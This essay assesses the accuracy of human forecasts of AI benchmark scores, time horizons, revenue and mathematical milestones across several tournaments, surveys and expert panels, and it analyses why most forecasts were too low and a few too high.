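Human forecasters can consider information that a fitted curve leaves out, such as news of a new training method. Many also write down their reasons, so we can sometimes tell why they were wrong. Since 2019, researchers have scored human forecasts of AI in several contests, surveys and panels. Most forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, but a few well-known ones were too high.

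### Early contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest with cash prizes in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the competition problems in MATH, and the forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that it was 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%.

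Bad luck explains part of the miss on MATH, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. The contest's website also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, four years after that result came out. The contest's forecasters underestimated progress on MATH but overestimated it on a test with images altered to fool a model.

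In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions and tried to persuade each other. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, and one was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a probability of 2.3%, and AI experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, the average probabilities they gave to the actual results were 9.7% and 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

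Those four misses are weaker evidence than they seem, since anyone who expected slow progress would probably have missed on all four. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including many on climate and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical forecaster did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical forecaster, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule.

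In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned another set of forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 questions with clear answers. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors went in opposite directions, so the forecasts showed no overall bias, but they were only a little better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers.

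Prieto found that forecasts made two years ahead scored about as well as those made less than a year ahead. This is surprising if a wrong slope caused most of the errors, since those errors grow with time. But forecasters can protect their scores by giving wider ranges for distant dates, and many of the questions weren't about AI capabilities. One asked about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

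### The survey for 2025

In an AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast how AI would change in 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue times 12.

| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
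| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the median forecasts were within four points of the high-elicitation forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues, and both sets of forecasts missed in the same directions. Some participants also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue.

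The nearly perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with 2% for earlier models. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median after it was about 10% too high. Pooling the two groups gave a forecast between these medians, which happened to be close to the actual result.

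The forecast for SWE-bench Verified is also less impressive than it looks. The model o3 had already scored 71.7%, and a forecaster who knew this and predicted no further progress would have missed by 9 points, compared with 7 for the median forecast.

Most participants came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A group like that has an advantage in a year of fast progress. However, the participants who expected this to happen after 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it sooner.

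The organizers repeated the survey for 2026, as they announced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The new survey closed on January 25 and covers the whole year, so final scores aren't available yet.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly survey of LEAP, a fixed panel with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

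In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Models had already made nearly all the progress that forecasters expected by December, according to the institute's report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

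The panel also predicted when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and even if it doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in about February 2027.

Another question was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with superforecasters, as de Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. This suggests that the later dates are wrong, although AI has not yet won.

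Many forecasters thought an early AI win would mean little. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) lists their reasons. Many of the questions are about weather, sports and financial data, which suit AI, and when many systems are tested every two weeks, one could win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this argument, but the superforecasters made these points before they knew the result.

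Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did better but were still too slow. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel:

| Question | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
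|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | perhaps too high, but within his range |

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.

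### Twenty-eight years too late

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, or about 29 years away. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. In November, AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

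Forecasters who followed AI closely did only somewhat better. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 60% probability that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He says he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and that he thought answering hard questions with known answers might be much easier than finding new ideas. The second reason concerns how benchmark scores relate to finding new ideas, so even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores wouldn't have let him predict when models would start to solve open problems.

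### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened by the end of 2025 and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

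The scenario's clearest error was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best actual score was 74.5%. Its prediction for OpenAI's revenue was slightly too low. Its accuracy on time horizons depends on the curve used for comparison, because the group mistakenly published a chart that didn't match its model. Progress was 66% as fast as the published curve, but 104% as fast as the model actually implied.

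Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were also too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. These cases show that forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Adding a fixed amount to every forecast to correct for the usual underestimate would have made these forecasts less accurate.

### Was Cotra's 24 hours right?

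In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed more than 100 hours instead. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a highest measurement of 27 hours. That is close to her first forecast and about a quarter of her revised one, though a new model could still raise the final figure in December.

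But METR got the 27-hour figure from new tasks. In January, Cotra had noted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that METR would have to write new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. She said this would change the mix of tasks somewhat, but that she wasn't thinking too hard about it.

The mix of tasks matters because tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. In March, Cotra wrote that models already seemed to have a horizon of more than 100 hours on software tasks with extremely precise instructions, such as building a C compiler. She thought it was much shorter on the less precise tasks in METR's suite. A suite with more of the precisely specified tasks would give the same model a longer horizon. METR's previous change of suite raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by more than half.

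A rough calculation suggests that the November suite gives lower readings than the old one. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best model would have reached about 68 hours nine months later. For the best model to reach 27 hours at that rate, Claude Opus 4.6 would have had to start at about five hours, the very bottom of METR's interval. The most likely explanation is a combination of an old estimate that was too high and new tasks that are harder for their length. Progress could also have slowed, but that would conflict with the doubling time METR measured on the new tasks.

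How much this matters depends on the question. Cotra originally forecast the longest horizon that METR would report, and she has done well on that so far. We don't know how well her forecast matches what models can do on tasks like the old ones. ErnestScribbler calculated a possible error in human times that would put the best model anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Cotra's central range was 15 to 40 hours, so the true answer could be below, inside or above it. METR could reduce this uncertainty by comparing the results of models it has run on both suites.

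In January she also named ten tasks in five areas, five that she thought AI would probably manage by December and five that it probably wouldn't. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of August. AI was well ahead of her forecast in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in video and planning events, though no AI was close to organizing a wedding. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

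### Outdated and missing measurements

Some forecasters started from an outdated number. The revenue question in the AI Digest survey gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants wrote that they had only multiplied the starting value by a growth rate. The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times $4.7 billion, and the same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. The outdated number therefore explains about half of the miss, measured as a ratio.

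The same thing happened in 2022, when superforecasters in the first stage of the persuasion tournament gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Steinhardt (2023) says in *AI forecasting two years in* that they had failed to foresee the result that raised the record from 7% to 50% around that time. Experts may have done better simply because they had heard about that result.

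In other cases, nobody had published the number that forecasters needed. When LEAP asked about the 80% time horizon, Anthropic had already built Claude Mythos Preview, but METR hadn't yet reported its horizon. The median expert expected the horizon to grow 2.3-fold by December, from 1.5 hours to 3.4. The same growth from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours would give 7 hours.

Forecasts about biology are a more worrying example. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much language models could help people do dangerous biological work. Some of the abilities they expected in the future already existed. Participants in the AI Digest survey made a similar mistake when they gave a 30% probability that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological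 and nuclear weapons to "high" in 2025, which it did. Many argued that models couldn't invent new threats. That was right as far as Epoch AI knows, but OpenAI's rule also covered models that help people with basic training create known ones.

Forecasters can sometimes estimate an AI capability that nobody has measured. In 2022, Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would give 74.2% on MMLU. Professional forecasters' median prediction for the following June was 72.5%, less than people could already achieve.

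### Elicitation and reporting

Forecasting the best published score also requires predicting how hard people will try to get a high score and whether they will publish it. In the AI Digest survey, many participants expected companies to withhold high Cybench scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny, but the companies published them. Other participants said only that the tasks were hard, without looking at the trend.

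The more cautious forecasters expected models to struggle on OSWorld because the tasks required them to understand what was on a screen, but a model can do many of the tasks by typing commands. These forecasters were wrong about elicitation, or how people would run the models. OSWorld's developers also altered most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores aren't for quite the same benchmark.

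### Wrong slopes and straight lines

Todd blames his early misses mainly on misjudging the rate of progress. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Participants in the 2022 tournament had faced the same choice, according to Rose Hadshar's summary of their written arguments. Some extrapolated from the newest models, while others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic AI predictions made without considering possible obstacles.

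LEAP's time-horizon forecasts imply growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December, or a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original long-run trend. METR had already reported a faster doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. The table shows how far each correction would have moved two median forecasts. For the faster growth, it uses the actual 4.75-fold increase in revenue over a year and METR's 131-day doubling time for the time horizon, assuming that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons.

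| Forecast | As made | With the right starting value | With faster growth | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $22 billion | $22 billion | $30 billion |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 7 hours | 5.8 hours | 12 hours |

In both cases, the wrong starting value caused at least as much error as the wrong slope, as one would expect in a forecast covering a year or less. Todd's own forecast was six hours, and in October he thought it was on track, so making both corrections may be too much.

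Todd's other mistake was to extrapolate scores in a straight line. He points out that on an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model scores 2% and its odds of a right answer double every two months. It scores 3.9% after two months and 39.5% after ten, but a straight line through the first two scores gives 11.6% at ten months. Near the top of the curve, the same mistake makes forecasts too high. If doubling the odds raises a score from 80% to 89%, the next doubling raises it to 94%, but a straight line gives 98%.

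This error probably matters most for new benchmarks, which usually start with scores near zero. Forecasters can avoid it by using a chart with the correct axis, without needing a theory of scaling. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

### Misses with no clear cause

For many misses, there isn't enough evidence to choose between these causes. Only a few dozen of the 421 participants in the AI Digest survey gave reasons. Of the 33 explanations on revenue, 22 were too vague to show even whether the writer had understood the question.

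FrontierMath scores rose to 94%, faster than Todd expected. He was assuming linear progress at the time, which may explain part of his error. Another part probably comes from Epoch AI's repair of the test in 2026, since a score of 94% may have been impossible on the faulty original. But the repair can't explain the whole error, because models had already passed his forecast of 32% by the end of 2025.

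We can't tell whether models improved more slowly than forecasters expected on SWE-bench Verified. The median forecast was 88%, which required the odds of success to grow 2.9-fold from o3's score of 71.7%. The odds grew only 1.7-fold if every task is valid. But if faulty tasks put the ceiling at 84%, as OpenAI's audit implied, the odds on valid tasks grew 4.5-fold, which is faster than forecast. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks explained the shortfall and suggested that it might be due to chance. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, which supports that doubt unless the model had memorized many of the solutions.

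The cause of the error on Cybench is just as unclear. The forecasters were wrong about what companies would publish, but models may also have improved faster than expected, and larger token budgets help newer models more than older ones on hacking tasks. The researchers who predicted 2054 for a mathematics problem may have misjudged the pace of progress, the difficulty of the problem or both, and their median date isn't enough to tell which.

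An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster understood the causes. In July 2022, Steinhardt predicted the best score on the MATH benchmark for June 2023 and listed the improvements he thought would produce it. The result, 69.6%, was close to the middle of his forecast, and most of the improvements he listed did happen. But he overlooked two things. Forgetting that larger models usually train on more data pushed his forecast down, and forgetting that the next record might come from a model with less specialized training in mathematics pushed it up.
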